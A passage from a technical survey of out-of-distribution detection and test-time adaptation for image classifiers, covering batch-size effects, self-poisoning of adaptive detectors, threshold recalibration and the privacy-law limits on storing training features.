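Larger groups also can't help when the average scores are the same. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 groups, even with 150 pictures in each. This is probably because pictures in the two collections look so similar that their likelihoods barely differ. Nalisnick and colleagues say the result is unsurprising because CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two collections have different classes. When a flow was trained on photographs of faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR pictures was closer to the training average than the average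 likelihood of new faces was.

A group can contain information that its average likelihood doesn't capture. In another comparison, which used a different type of generative model (PixelCNN) trained on pictures of clothing, the typicality test rejected 1% of the groups of letters at every group size. A test that used the model's gradients to compare the pictures more directly with training pictures rejected 36% of pairs and all groups of ten. But this test needs some of the training data when it runs, and it was too slow for an online system on larger natural images.

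### What happens when batches shrink

Adaptation methods that depend on clusters need several pictures of each class. Schlachter and Yang ran GLC on DomainNet one batch of 128 pictures at a time. The target has 295 classes in the open-partial setting, so fewer than half of them could appear in any batch. Running GLC this way lowered the H-score from 43.8% to 31.0%, and in the partial setting it lowered accuracy from 27.0% to 14.8%.

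VisDA's target has only nine classes in the open-partial setting, so each batch has about 14 pictures per class. GLC raised the H-score there from 26.9% to 39.1%. The number of inputs per class therefore matters more than the size of the batch. But 39.1% is far below the 73.1% that GLC reached with the whole set available. Some of that gap arises because GLC had to answer during adaptation instead of afterwards.

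One DomainNet test, from photographs to sketches, compared three adaptation methods at progressively smaller batch sizes, starting at 128 pictures. The unadapted model scored 38.6%. GLC scored only 23.0% at 128 pictures and fell towards random guessing as batches shrank. OWTTT started at 42.9% but dropped below the unadapted model at a batch size of 32. COMET started at about 46% and still clearly beat the unadapted model with only eight pictures per batch.

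Schlachter and Yang suggest that OWTTT fails because it sets its threshold by splitting scores into two groups, and a small batch gives a poor estimate of their distribution. But OWTTT also keeps earlier scores, which should reduce this problem, so noisier network updates may contribute too.

COMET depends less on the batch because it bases its pseudo-labels on each picture's entropy and keeps a prototype for each class. A picture of a dog can be pulled towards the dog prototype even if it's the only dog in the batch. The version with source prototypes lost almost no performance with batches of eight pictures, while the version that builds its prototypes from the stream began to get worse when batches shrank to 16.

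OT-DETECTOR depends on its batch in a different way. It treats matching pictures to class names as a transport problem. Each of $n$ pictures has a mass of $1/n$, each of $K$ names must receive a mass of $1/K$, and the cost of moving mass is one minus the cosine similarity between picture and name. If $p_{ij}$ is the mass that picture $i$ sends to name $j$ and $c_{ij}$ is the cost, the score is

$$S_i = \alpha \max_j p_{ij} + (1-\alpha)\Big(1 - \sum_j p_{ij}\,c_{ij}\Big)$$

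and a high score means a familiar picture.

With only one picture, every name has to receive its share from that picture, so $p_{1j} = 1/K$ whatever the picture shows, and the first term is the same for a dog and a raccoon. With 16 pictures and 1,000 names, each picture has to spread its mass over at least 63 names. A picture can send most of its mass to the name that fits it only when there are about as many pictures as names.

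The next table shows how much seeing many inputs at once matters. Its figures are averages over four unknown datasets, with the ImageNet classes as known. MCM and NegLabel score one picture at a time. The second row adds OT-DETECTOR's step of examining 256 random crops of each picture, which also works on one picture at a time.

| Method | Pictures scored together | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
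| MCM | 1 | 42.7% | 0.908 |
| MCM with crops | 1 | 38.7% | 0.913 |
| NegLabel | 1 | 25.4% | 0.942 |
| OT-DETECTOR | 16 | 60.4% | 0.866 |
| OT-DETECTOR | 128 | 42.8% | 0.903 |
| OT-DETECTOR | 512 | 36.2% | 0.918 |
| OT-DETECTOR | 2,048 | 29.0% | 0.932 |
| OT-DETECTOR | whole test set | 23.7% | 0.945 |

OT-DETECTOR beats plain MCM only when it processes at least 256 pictures together, and it needs at least 512 to beat MCM with crops. It beats NegLabel only when it has the whole test set. Even this lead is probably overstated, because Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each unknown dataset. They acknowledge that their method can't judge individual pictures in real time.

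### Working with one input at a time

DART sorts its first batch into likely known and likely unknown pictures, which it can't do with a single picture. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a warm-up that set up the two prototypes with 10, 20 or 200 unlabelled pictures, half of them unknown. They then processed pictures one at a time, and each new picture moved only the nearer prototype.

| How DART ran | Average AUROC over five unknown datasets | AUROC for Places (scenes) |
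|---|---|---|
| 10 pictures, then one at a time | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 20 pictures, then one at a time | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 200 pictures, then one at a time | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Batches of 200 throughout | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a warm-up of 20 pictures is enough for most of the datasets, but Places is a clear exception. There, processing pictures one at a time instead of in batches lowered AUROC by 20 points even after a warm-up of 200, so the later batches evidently helped too. Part of the gap may come from the measurement, because the single-picture test pooled scores from the whole stream, while the batch test computed AUROC for each batch and averaged the results.

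Getting enough unknown pictures into the warm-up may be harder than collecting 20 inputs. If 1% of inputs are unknown, 82% of random groups of 20 contain none, and finding ten unknowns takes about 1,000 inputs. DART also performs worse in batches when unknowns are rare. In a test with photographs of plants and animals as the unknowns, its AUROC was 0.96 when 50% of each batch was unknown, 0.94 at 20%, and 0.70 at 10%.

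Most of that loss disappeared when DART began with five evenly mixed batches and then updated its prototypes more slowly. Its AUROC was then 0.96 with 10% unknown inputs and 0.89 with 1%. But at the usual batch size, those five batches contain 500 unknown pictures. In this test, having many unknown inputs mattered more at the start than later.

OriTTA, from *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, October 2026), updates the network itself from single pictures. It doesn't need a batch because it calculates its targets before any input arrives. For each class, it starts from random pixels and adjusts them until the network confidently assigns the image to that class. It then uses these images and the last layer's weights to calculate an ideal point for each class in the feature space. OriTTA learns from a new picture only if its features lie within a cone around the predicted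 class's direction and are closer to the ideal point than those of most earlier pictures in that cone.

OriTTA also keeps one recent picture for each predicted class and regularly moves the features of these pictures back towards their ideal points. If the network assigns more than a quarter of the stored pictures to a single class, OriTTA restores the original weights.

On corrupted ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-50, OriTTA was 49.6% accurate when the network was reset for each corruption, compared with 46.9% for the next best method and 24.1% for Tent. When the network kept its changes through all 15 corruptions, OriTTA was 40.8% accurate, compared with 27.3% for the next best method and 1.3% for Tent. Three recent methods also failed unpredictably. In 100 runs with artificial fog, their accuracy fell below 5% in a third to two thirds of the runs, while OriTTA's never did.

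The order of the inputs matters as well as their number. If all the dogs arrive before the first frog, even a large batch can give a method little information about frogs. In tests with a vision transformer processing one picture at a time, the accuracy of an older method, EATA, fell from 62.2% to 45.6% when each class arrived in one block, while OriTTA's rose slightly, from 65.6% to 66.2%.

However, every picture in the main tests belonged to a known class, so Hwang and colleagues show that a network can adapt to a change in appearance from single inputs, but not that it can also reject unknown classes. A raccoon whose features fell inside the dog cone could be classified as a dog, and OriTTA would learn from it. If the prediction was confident enough, the raccoon would also become the stored example of a dog until another picture replaced it.

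### What a running memory can replace

Many quantities that seem to need a batch are averages, which a system can update as each input arrives. The Gaussian mixture method updates its class means and covariances this way. If every input counts equally, the final average is the same as if all the inputs had arrived together. A system can also set a threshold using a list of recent scores instead of a batch, as ROSITA does.

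A streaming method that stores its last ten scores can average them to run the group test described above, but it can't use inputs that haven't arrived yet. Suppose ten unknown inputs arrive in a row after a long run of known ones. The chance that the average is above the threshold is 9% after the first unknown input, 47% after the fifth and 94% after the tenth. By then, the system has already answered the earlier ones. A method with the whole target set can use the tenth input to correct its answer for the first, but a streaming method can do so only if its users can wait for an answer or accept a later correction.

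Stored features also go out of date when the network changes, because the updated network would give the same picture different features. OriTTA avoids this by storing pictures and running them through the current network again, and DART by leaving the network unchanged. A slowly updated average gradually reduces the weight of old features, but in the meantime it mixes features from different versions of the network.

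Rare classes are harder still, because GLC finds each picture's four nearest neighbours, which should ideally belong to the same class. If raccoons make up one in 1,000 inputs, a memory has to cover about 4,000 past inputs to hold four raccoons on average.

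## Is it safer to keep the detector fixed or to let it adapt?

A running memory helps only if the right inputs enter it. Updating a detector from the system's own guesses can make the detector worse, but a fixed detector can become unsuitable as the inputs change. Recent studies have measured both problems, mostly under different conditions.

### How fixed detectors fail

A fixed detector can still rank inputs well after its threshold has become unsuitable. Balachandran measured this in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (July 2026), using 96 combinations of a network, a known dataset and an unknown one, across photographs, text and scanned documents. The detector scored each input by its distance to its nearest neighbours. A threshold set on the training data to give false alarms on 10% of known inputs gave them on 19.4%.

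The features of new known inputs had a different variance from those of the training data. Shifting the training features to the new average closed none of the gap. Correcting both the average and the variance closed about 75% of it when the new values were known exactly, but only 38% when the system had to estimate them from the stream.

However, this drift came from the gap between training data and fresh test data, not from fog or a new camera. A threshold set on held-out test inputs gave 10.0% false alarms. Balachandran assumes a deployed system has only its training data, but a developer who sets aside some known inputs beforehand could probably avoid much of this error.

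Corruption can also damage the detector's ranking of inputs, which changing the threshold cannot fix. The table shows the AUROC from Lee and colleagues' tests of DART, in which the known and unknown pictures underwent the same corruption. OODD, the other adaptive method in the table, keeps a fixed store of training features and a changing store of inputs it treats as unknown.

| Detector | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
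|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| ODIN | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ViM | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| OODD (adaptive) | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| DART (adaptive) | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

On ImageNet, the three fixed detectors that rely on training statistics fell to chance or below, while ODIN hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, the same three did no worse than the softmax baseline. The CIFAR-100 network was trained on artificially varied pictures, which may have made its features less sensitive to corruption. A developer can therefore reduce the loss in detection performance without adaptation by choosing a different score or a more robust network.

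DART's lead depends on known and unknown inputs sharing the same conditions. When the known pictures were severely corrupted and the unknown ones only mildly, its AUROC was 0.003, which means it ranked the two groups almost perfectly backwards. Lee and colleagues suspect that the known pictures then had lower softmax probabilities than the unknown ones, so DART's check for swapped prototypes failed to detect the problem. They consider such a difference in corruption unlikely when all the pictures come from one camera. Their main tests also used batches that were half unknown, which would be rare in real streams.

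### How a store of unknowns fills with known inputs

Balachandran tested a store like OODD's on streams with far fewer unknown inputs. After each batch, the detector adds the most unfamiliar-looking inputs, a fixed share of the batch, to its store and then treats new inputs that resemble them as suspicious. If it adds a tenth of each batch of 64, seven pictures of unusual-looking dogs, frogs and birds enter the store even when the batch contains no raccoon.

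Such batches are common in bursty streams because the unknown inputs arrive together, with long stretches between bursts. When at most 10% of the inputs in these streams were unknown, more than 90% of the store ended up being known inputs. The AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than for the same detector without updates. In a repeat with new random seeds, the drop was 0.114. When 1% of the inputs were unknown and arrived in bursts, the updates made detection worse in all 96 combinations.

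A store of supposedly known inputs did much less harm, lowering the AUROC by 0.026, because most inputs in these streams really are known. Adding more inputs at a time to the store of unknowns increased the harm. In a smaller test, the loss grew from 0.08 when the detector added 5% of each batch to 0.37 when it added half.

Mistakes in the store can also cause further mistakes. If an odd-looking dog enters, similar dogs look more suspicious and are more likely to follow. Let $\rho$ be the share of the store that is wrong. Balachandran found that the expected share of wrong inputs among the next additions follows a straight line:

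$$q(\rho) = a + b\rho$$

Here $a$ is the share that would be wrong even with a clean store, and the slope $b$ measures how strongly existing mistakes produce new ones. If $b$ is below one, the store settles where $q(\rho) = \rho$, which gives

$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

or at 100% if this formula gives more than that. With $a = 0.02$, a slope of 0.5 leads to a store that is 4% wrong, and a slope of 0.9 to one that is 20% wrong. If $b$ is one or more, the store eventually fills with mistakes however small $a$ is.

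Across all the streams, the slope was 0.947 and $a$ was 0.048, which predicts that about 91% of the store will be wrong. Balachandran concludes that such detectors operate just below the critical slope, but the separate figures for each share of unknown inputs suggest a different cause. The last column applies the formula to the measured values.

| Unknown inputs in the stream | $a$ | $b$ | Predicted share of the store that is wrong |
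|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

When unknown inputs are rare, nearly every addition to the store is wrong from the start, so feedback hardly matters. Feedback is strong when unknown inputs are common, but there are few mistakes for it to multiply. The rule requiring an addition after every batch therefore causes most of the harm when 1% of inputs are unknown. This also helps explain how OODD could have the highest AUROC on corrupted CIFAR-100 in Lee and colleagues' tests, where half the inputs were unknown.

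Detectors that compare images with names face a similar problem. *TINS* (2026) extends NegLabel by learning new negative descriptions from suspicious inputs during use. If dogs are a known class, an odd picture of a dog can add a negative description that fits other dogs. Even a correct description carries a risk because it lowers the NegLabel scores of known inputs. TINS therefore keeps the new descriptions away from the known classes and limits how many it stores.

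### Admitting inputs only on evidence from a fixed reserve

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, ignores the store when it decides what to add. It compares each input with a reserve of known inputs that never changes. If $p$ is the share of the reserve that looks at least as unfamiliar, counting the input itself, the evidence for adding the input is

$$e = 0.1\,p^{-0.9}$$

From a batch of 64, WARDEN adds $k$ inputs to its store only if each has evidence of at least $640/k$. With a reserve of 1,500, an input that looks more unfamiliar than everything in the reserve has $p = 1/1501$ and evidence of about 72. WARDEN therefore adds nothing unless at least nine such inputs arrive in the same batch, so it never stores a lone raccoon.

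Because the store doesn't influence later additions, old mistakes can't cause new ones. Balachandran proves that this limit on wrong additions holds even if an attacker chooses the unknown inputs. In the main tests, at most 11.1% of the store was wrong. But an attacker can still evade detection. When Balachandran moved the features of unknown inputs most of the way towards those of known ones, the detection rate fell from 62% to 0.4%.

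Safe updating did not improve detection. WARDEN ranks inputs with the original fixed score, so its AUROC is unchanged by design. It uses the store only as a second reason to reject an input, and the median gain from this was zero. Splitting the permitted false alarms between two checks also lowered detection by 11 percentage points, compared with using them all for the fixed score. Even adding thousands of correctly identified known inputs to the detector's record changed the AUROC by less than 0.005.

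These results support keeping the ranking fixed when inputs drift only a little. They don't settle whether to adapt it in heavy fog, where Lee and colleagues found large gains from adaptation. WARDEN's guarantee also holds only if current known inputs resemble the reserve, which they wouldn't in fog.

### What happens when the network itself adapts

Changing the network can improve recognition of known objects while making unknown ones harder to detect. Li and Shelhamer measured both effects in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (June 2026). Each batch contained 100 corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and 100 unknown ones, which were house numbers or CIFAR-100 objects with the same corruption. They restored the original network after each type of corruption.

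| Method | Accuracy, house numbers as unknowns | AUROC | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 as unknowns | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 0.779 | 81.7% | 0.776 |
| Tent | 85.3% | 0.700 | 87.2% | 0.770 |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 0.681 | 86.7% | 0.777 |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 0.872 | 85.6% | 0.815 |
| Tent with sigmoid outputs | 85.1% | 0.830 | 86.1% | 0.814 |

All four adaptive methods raised accuracy on known objects. With house numbers as the unknowns, Tent made detection worse, as did SoTTA, which learns only from confident predictions. UniEnt, which lowers the network's confidence on suspected unknowns, improved detection. The fourth method gives each class a separate probability, so a raccoon can get a low probability for every class. It needs no filter for unknown inputs, but Li and Shelhamer first had to retrain the last layer on the source data. With CIFAR-100 objects as the unknowns,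 the harm and the gains were smaller.

In Gao and colleagues' test, the network kept its changes from one corruption to the next. Tent reduced accuracy as well as AUROC, and UniEnt improved detection more than it did here. If the resets here explain the difference, letting changes accumulate makes a harmful method worse and a helpful one better.

Li and Shelhamer also varied the share of unknown inputs, using corrupted ImageNet pictures with ImageNet-O as the unknowns and no resets. As unknown inputs rose from 25% to 75% of each batch, UniEnt's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 32.4% and Tent's from 7.2% to 4.0%, compared with 18.2% for the unadapted network. Detection stayed near chance, with UniEnt's AUROC rising from 0.47 to 0.54, compared with 0.44 without adaptation.

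In another test, one, two or three batches of only unknown pictures followed each batch of known ones. Lengthening these bursts from one batch to three lowered UniEnt's accuracy from 35.7% to 32.5% but left its AUROC at about 0.50. Li and Shelhamer conclude that mixing known and unknown inputs within a batch matters more than bursts do. Their conclusion doesn't contradict Balachandran's findings, because at least a quarter of the inputs were unknown in all of these tests. Longer bursts also raised the overall share of unknown inputs from 50% to 75%, so the test didn't isolate the effect of timing.

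Part of the sensitivity to mixed batches comes from the network's design. With batch normalisation, raccoons can change the features of dogs in the same batch, whereas layer normalisation, common in vision transformers, normalises each input separately. SAR is a variant of Tent that skips unreliable inputs. When the share of unknowns rose from 25% to 75%, the accuracy of a batch-normalised ResNet using SAR fell from 29.6% to 18.4%, while that of a transformer using SAR rose from 54.4% to 55.6%.

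Success on one kind of shift is also weak evidence that a method will succeed on another. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, UniEnt's AUROC was 0.39 and Tent's was 0.51. SoTTA, which had done worst against house numbers, reached 0.78.

The newest method, UAPA, handles changes in the share of unknown inputs better. Hu and colleagues varied that share from 10% to 90% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and found that UAPA beat the other methods throughout on a combined measure of classification and rejection. But when they divided CIFAR's own classes into known and unknown ones, UAPA raised the AUROC from 0.47 to 0.64, while recalculating the batch mean and variance alone raised it to 0.62. When every batch contained a single class, UAPA's AUROC on corrupted Tiny ImageNet was 0.53, compared with 0.48 without adaptation.

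### Drift and contamination can look the same

A more cautious form of adaptation changes only the threshold. Balachandran's CDC method starts from an upper estimate of the share of unknown inputs. If at most 5% of 1,000 recent inputs are unknown, at least 950 are known. Rejecting 95 inputs then keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 10%, even if all 95 are known. CDC rejects slightly fewer to allow for sampling error.

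In all 1,695 test streams where drift had noticeably disrupted the fixed threshold, CDC kept false alarms below 10%, with an average of 4.2%. But it caught a median of only 67% as many unknown inputs as a threshold set with labelled data.

Balachandran proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable without labels by constructing two worlds that produce the same stream of scores. Suppose the original threshold rejects the most unfamiliar 10% of known inputs. In the contaminated world, 50 of 1,000 inputs are unknown, and their scores match those of that 10%. The threshold therefore rejects 95 of the 950 known inputs and all 50 unknown ones, 145 in total. In the drifted world, all 1,000 inputs are known, but conditions have changed so that 145 scores fall beyond the threshold, in the same pattern.

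In the drifted world, the system may reject only 100 of those 145 inputs if it is to keep false alarms at 10%. It can't tell the worlds apart, so it must use the same threshold in the contaminated one, where it catches only 69% of the unknown inputs. In general, with a false-alarm limit $\alpha$ and a share $\pi$ of unknown inputs, the highest detection rate it can guarantee is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.10}{0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} \approx 0.69$$

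The cap is 0.92 when 1% of inputs are unknown and 0.53 when 10% are. It describes the worst case, in which unknown inputs score exactly like unusual known ones. Most benchmark unknowns are easier to distinguish, so CDC's 67% doesn't show that it performs as well as possible on them. Unlike the learnability theorems, the proof is about where to set a threshold rather than whether a system can learn to detect unknowns.

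A fixed threshold catches all 50 unknown inputs in the contaminated world with 10% false alarms, but its false-alarm rate is 14.5% in the drifted world. Keeping the threshold fixed is therefore safer when missing an unknown input does more harm than an unnecessary check, as with an unfamiliar disease on a scan. Recalibrating is safer when excess alarms would overwhelm reviewers.

### What labels change

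Labeling a few inputs can show which of the two worlds the system is in. In the contaminated world, 50 of the 145 inputs beyond the threshold are unknown. If a person checked ten of the 145 at random, the chance of finding no unknown input would be about 1.2%. Rare unknowns are harder to find. If only 1% of all inputs were unknown, 10 of the 109 inputs beyond the threshold would be unknown, and ten random checks would miss them all about 37% of the time.

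*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses human labels to adjust the threshold of any fixed score. People check every rejected input and a small random share of accepted ones. Only the random checks can reveal unknown inputs that the system accepted. If people check 10% of accepted inputs and find three unknown ones, the system counts them as 30.

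Their guarantee limits the share of unknown inputs let through, which they call the false positive rate, whereas Balachandran's limits false alarms. People check every input at first, and the system accepts inputs unchecked only once its estimated error plus a safety margin is below a limit such as 5%. This takes far more than ten labels. By the formula for the margin, 95% confidence with 100 candidate thresholds requires roughly 15,000 labelled unknown inputs. If 1% of inputs are unknown, people would have to check about 1.5 million inputs first.

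A better score would let the system accept more known inputs at the same level of safety. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, therefore also train a new score on the labelled unknown inputs and stored known ones. The new score replaces the old one only if it accepts clearly more known inputs at a safe threshold. They prove the guarantee for a version that estimates each score's errors only from labels collected after training it, so that no score is tested on its own training examples. The proof also requires the kinds of known and unknown inputs to stay the same. If they change, too many unknown inputs can get through until new labels correct the threshold.

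## What privacy and memory limits rule out

WARDEN needs a reserve of known inputs, and ASAT trains on stored ones, but much adaptation research assumes that training data are unavailable. Lin and colleagues write that source prototypes are often unavailable because of privacy, copyright or computing limits, and Schlachter and Yang mention privacy, memory and accessibility. These obstacles rule out different things. Privacy law depends on whether a record can identify someone, who holds it and why. Copyright and contracts can cover pictures that show no people, and a memory limit applies whatever the data contain.

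### What data protection law restricts

Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) sets the EU's basic rules. Organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with those purposes. They may hold only the data they need for those purposes, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as necessary. The limits on purpose and storage time are looser for research, subject to safeguards. The controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must be able to show that it complies.

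These limits still allow some training data to be kept. A hospital that trained a classifier on its own scans may have good grounds for keeping a record of them if the screen needs one, but it has to justify how much it keeps. Storing the features of every scan for a nearest-neighbour detector would be hard to justify if a 1% sample works about as well, as Sun and colleagues found on ImageNet.

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, but a trained network isn't necessarily anonymous just because it contains weights rather than scans. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, sets out a test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting anyone's data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant.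 Regulators have to judge this case by case, and may expect a public model to withstand more attacks than one that only employees can use.

Even strictly source-free adaptation therefore doesn't automatically take a hospital outside the GDPR, because the network it receives may contain personal data. The EDPB's opinion is also an incomplete guide for hospitals because it doesn't cover special-category data, which include health data, or the question of which purposes are compatible (Mondaq, *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*).

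Whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them, according to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which the board put out for consultation in July. For example, a hospital might replace patients' names with codes and send feature vectors to a university. The vectors remain personal data for the hospital, which has the key to the codes, but may be anonymous for the university if it has no realistic way to identify the patients. However, a vendor working on the hospital's instructions must treat the data as personal whenever the hospital could identify the patients, even if the vendor couldn't, according to Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026).

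These rules may change. In October 2026, the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on amending the GDPR. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), their text keeps the definition of personal data and adds an article on coded data that follows the approach of the draft guidelines. The campaign group noyb interprets the text as narrowing the definition, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position, so the changes are not law.

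In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule binds healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It doesn't cover de-identified data. An organisation can de-identify records by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier, such as names, exact dates and full-face photographs, provided it doesn't know that the remaining information could identify someone. It can also rely on an expert's finding that the risk of identifying someone is very small. The rule sets no general limit on how long a hospital may keep patient data, but contractors must agree to return or destroy the data when their contract ends, where feasible.

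Removing names and dates does not always prevent identification. *FedDyMem* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study that re-identified patients from chest X-rays.

### Contracts, copyright and cost

Some data are confidential even though they contain no personal information. Chen and colleagues point out that pictures of flawless circuit boards and silicon wafers can reveal a factory's designs, materials and inspection criteria. A manufacturer's contract can forbid a supplier from keeping such pictures, and its wording determines whether the ban also covers class means. A licence to train on copyrighted pictures might not permit sharing them, although a file of class means contains no pictures.

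Memory limits are often easier to overcome than privacy limits. A device that can't hold 10.5 GB of ImageNet features may still have room for the 25 MB of means and covariances that a Mahalanobis detector needs. In that case, the device can't run the detector because the supplier didn't provide those statistics.

### What each kind of record reveals

The table ranks what a screen may keep, starting with the most revealing.

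| What the system keeps | Examples | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | OriTTA's stored pictures | everything in the picture |
| Features of individual inputs | nearest neighbour, GLC, ROSITA | whether someone was in the data, what the collection contained, a rough picture |
| Network weights | every method | sometimes the same things, but usually less clearly |
| Class means and covariances | Mahalanobis, Gaussian mixture | what a group has in common, or one person's features if the group is tiny |
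| One threshold | softmax, energy | at most the score of one input |

Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) summarises three tests for anonymity from the EDPB's draft guidelines. The data should not contain a unique record of one person, allow anyone to link a record to the same person elsewhere, or support a specific and meaningful inference. A stored feature vector is normally unique, so it fails the first test. It may also fail the second, because a detector that finds similar features could match two scans of the same patient. The mean of a thousand scans passes the first test more easily. Failing a test doesn't automatically make data personal, but the organisation then has to assess the risk more closely.

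Chen and colleagues measured some of these risks in federated learning, where several organisations (clients) train a detector together without pooling their raw data. They simulated a server that follows the rules but also analyses the messages it receives for information about the clients. The clients had pictures of carpet, grid, leather, tile and wood in different proportions. The researchers used one attack to guess which texture was most common in a client's data, and another to guess whether a particular picture was in a client's training set.

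| What the server receives | Most common texture guessed correctly | Membership AUROC | Members found with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of individual pictures | 94.7% | 0.754 | 39.4% |
| Updates to the network's weights | 66.8% | 0.602 | 6.2% |
| Averaged features | 54.9% | 0.531 | 2.9% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 20% | 0.5 | 1% |

The 94.7% is balanced accuracy, which gives each texture equal weight. An attacker who can tell carpet from leather learns little about any person, but the same kind of attack on hospitals might reveal what sort of patients they treat. Membership in a training set can be sensitive too. If the set contains only people with a certain disease, knowing that someone's scan is in it reveals that person's diagnosis.

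Averaging gave the best protection in this test, but it didn't make the data anonymous. The server still guessed the main texture correctly more than twice as often as chance. Weight updates leaked more than averaged features, so sharing a model instead of features isn't always safer. However, these updates came from a single client during training, and the weights of a finished network may reveal less.

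Chen and colleagues also tried to reconstruct pictures, including brain scans, from the features. They measured the results with FID, which rises as two sets of images become less alike. In one attack on the brain scans, averaging raised the FID from 240 to 353. In another, which had worked less well to begin with, averaging raised it only from 366 to 396.

### What protection costs in detection

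Under the strictest limit, a screen could use only the network and a threshold. The energy score needs nothing else, but in Yang and colleagues' tests on specialised image collections, it wrongly rejected about twice as many known inputs as the Mahalanobis distance when both detected the same share of images from other domains. Teacher-guided training reduced both error rates without adding anything for the user to store. For colon tissue, it raised the effective number of directions the features use from 5.2 to 12.1. Ordinary fine-tuning of a large pretrained model does not replace this training, because the effective number of directions falls again during fine-tuning.

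Federated training keeps raw data with their owners, the clients, but it can make detection much worse. The standard method, FedAvg, averages the clients' network weights. Chen and colleagues tested three existing anomaly detectors and found that replacing pooled training with FedAvg lowered each one's average AUROC by 9 to 13 points on a scale of 100. Each client had a different mix of normal pictures, and averaging didn't preserve what each network had learned about its client's mix.

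In FedDyMem, each client condenses its features into a fixed number of weighted averages, and the server groups the averages from all clients with K-means to form a shared memory. Its average AUROC over six tasks was only 1.0 point lower than when the same detector trained on pooled data.

Stronger privacy protection could make detection worse. Secure aggregation encrypts the clients' messages so that the server sees only their sum. The server could then average the clients' memories but could not cluster them with ordinary K-means. When Chen and colleagues replaced K-means with averaging, without encryption, the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.928 on textures, from 0.893 to 0.859 on brain scans and from 0.803 to 0.781 on chest X-rays.

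Another option is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's data can change the result only slightly. If $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one person's record, a procedure $A$ must satisfy

$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(D') \in S) + \delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible results. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection. For the mean of $n$ feature vectors of length 1, it is enough to add Gaussian noise to each number with a standard deviation of

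$$\sigma = \frac{2}{n} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this is 0.0075 for a class with 1,300 pictures and 0.19 for one with 50. The noise shifts every input's squared distance from that mean by the same amount, which doesn't affect their order. It also adds an amount that varies between inputs. For inputs with a true squared distance of 0.49, the varying part is typically about 0.01 in the large class and 0.27 in the small one. The noise would therefore have little effect on detection for a common condition, but could make the detector unreliable for a rare disease. The Mahalanobis distance is more fragile because it also needs a covariance matrix, and where known inputs hardly vary, even slight noise can exceed the true variance.

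### When the incoming data are more sensitive

A classifier trained on public photographs may later process medical images, so the incoming data can need more protection than the training data. According to the EDPB's 2024 opinion, the GDPR applies to personal data that an organisation collects while using a model, even if the model itself is anonymous.

Some source-free methods replace one privacy problem with another. GLC, for example, doesn't use the source images but stores the features of every target image. Even a method that stores no individual inputs, such as COMET, may retain information about them in its updated weights. A detector whose weights stay fixed can discard each input as soon as it has screened it.

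The privacy risk also depends on who runs the system. A hospital normally keeps scans in its patients' records anyway, so a short-term memory inside its own network may add little risk. Keeping the same memory on a vendor's server gives another organisation a copy of the scans.

Running averages need care as well. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026) gives an example in which six engineers earn €550,000 in total and five of them earn €480,000. Anyone who knows both totals can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. A prototype that changes after every input has the same weakness:

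$$h_{n+1} = (n+1)\,\mu_{n+1} - n\,\mu_n$$

If the mean of a feature is 10 after nine patients and 10.3 after the tenth, the tenth patient's value is 13. Someone who sees the prototype before and after the update can recover the patient's whole feature vector this way. Updating the prototype only after many inputs and deleting old versions reduce the risk.

### Memory and delay on devices

Schlachter and colleagues compared three ways of carrying information from one batch to the next. An earlier method stores a queue of the features and predictions of 55,388 inputs, COMET stores a second copy of the network, and their own method stores a Gaussian mixture. The sizes below assume a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 4 bytes per number.

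| What the device carries forward | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Queue of 55,388 inputs, features only | 450 MB |
| Second copy of the network | 100 MB |
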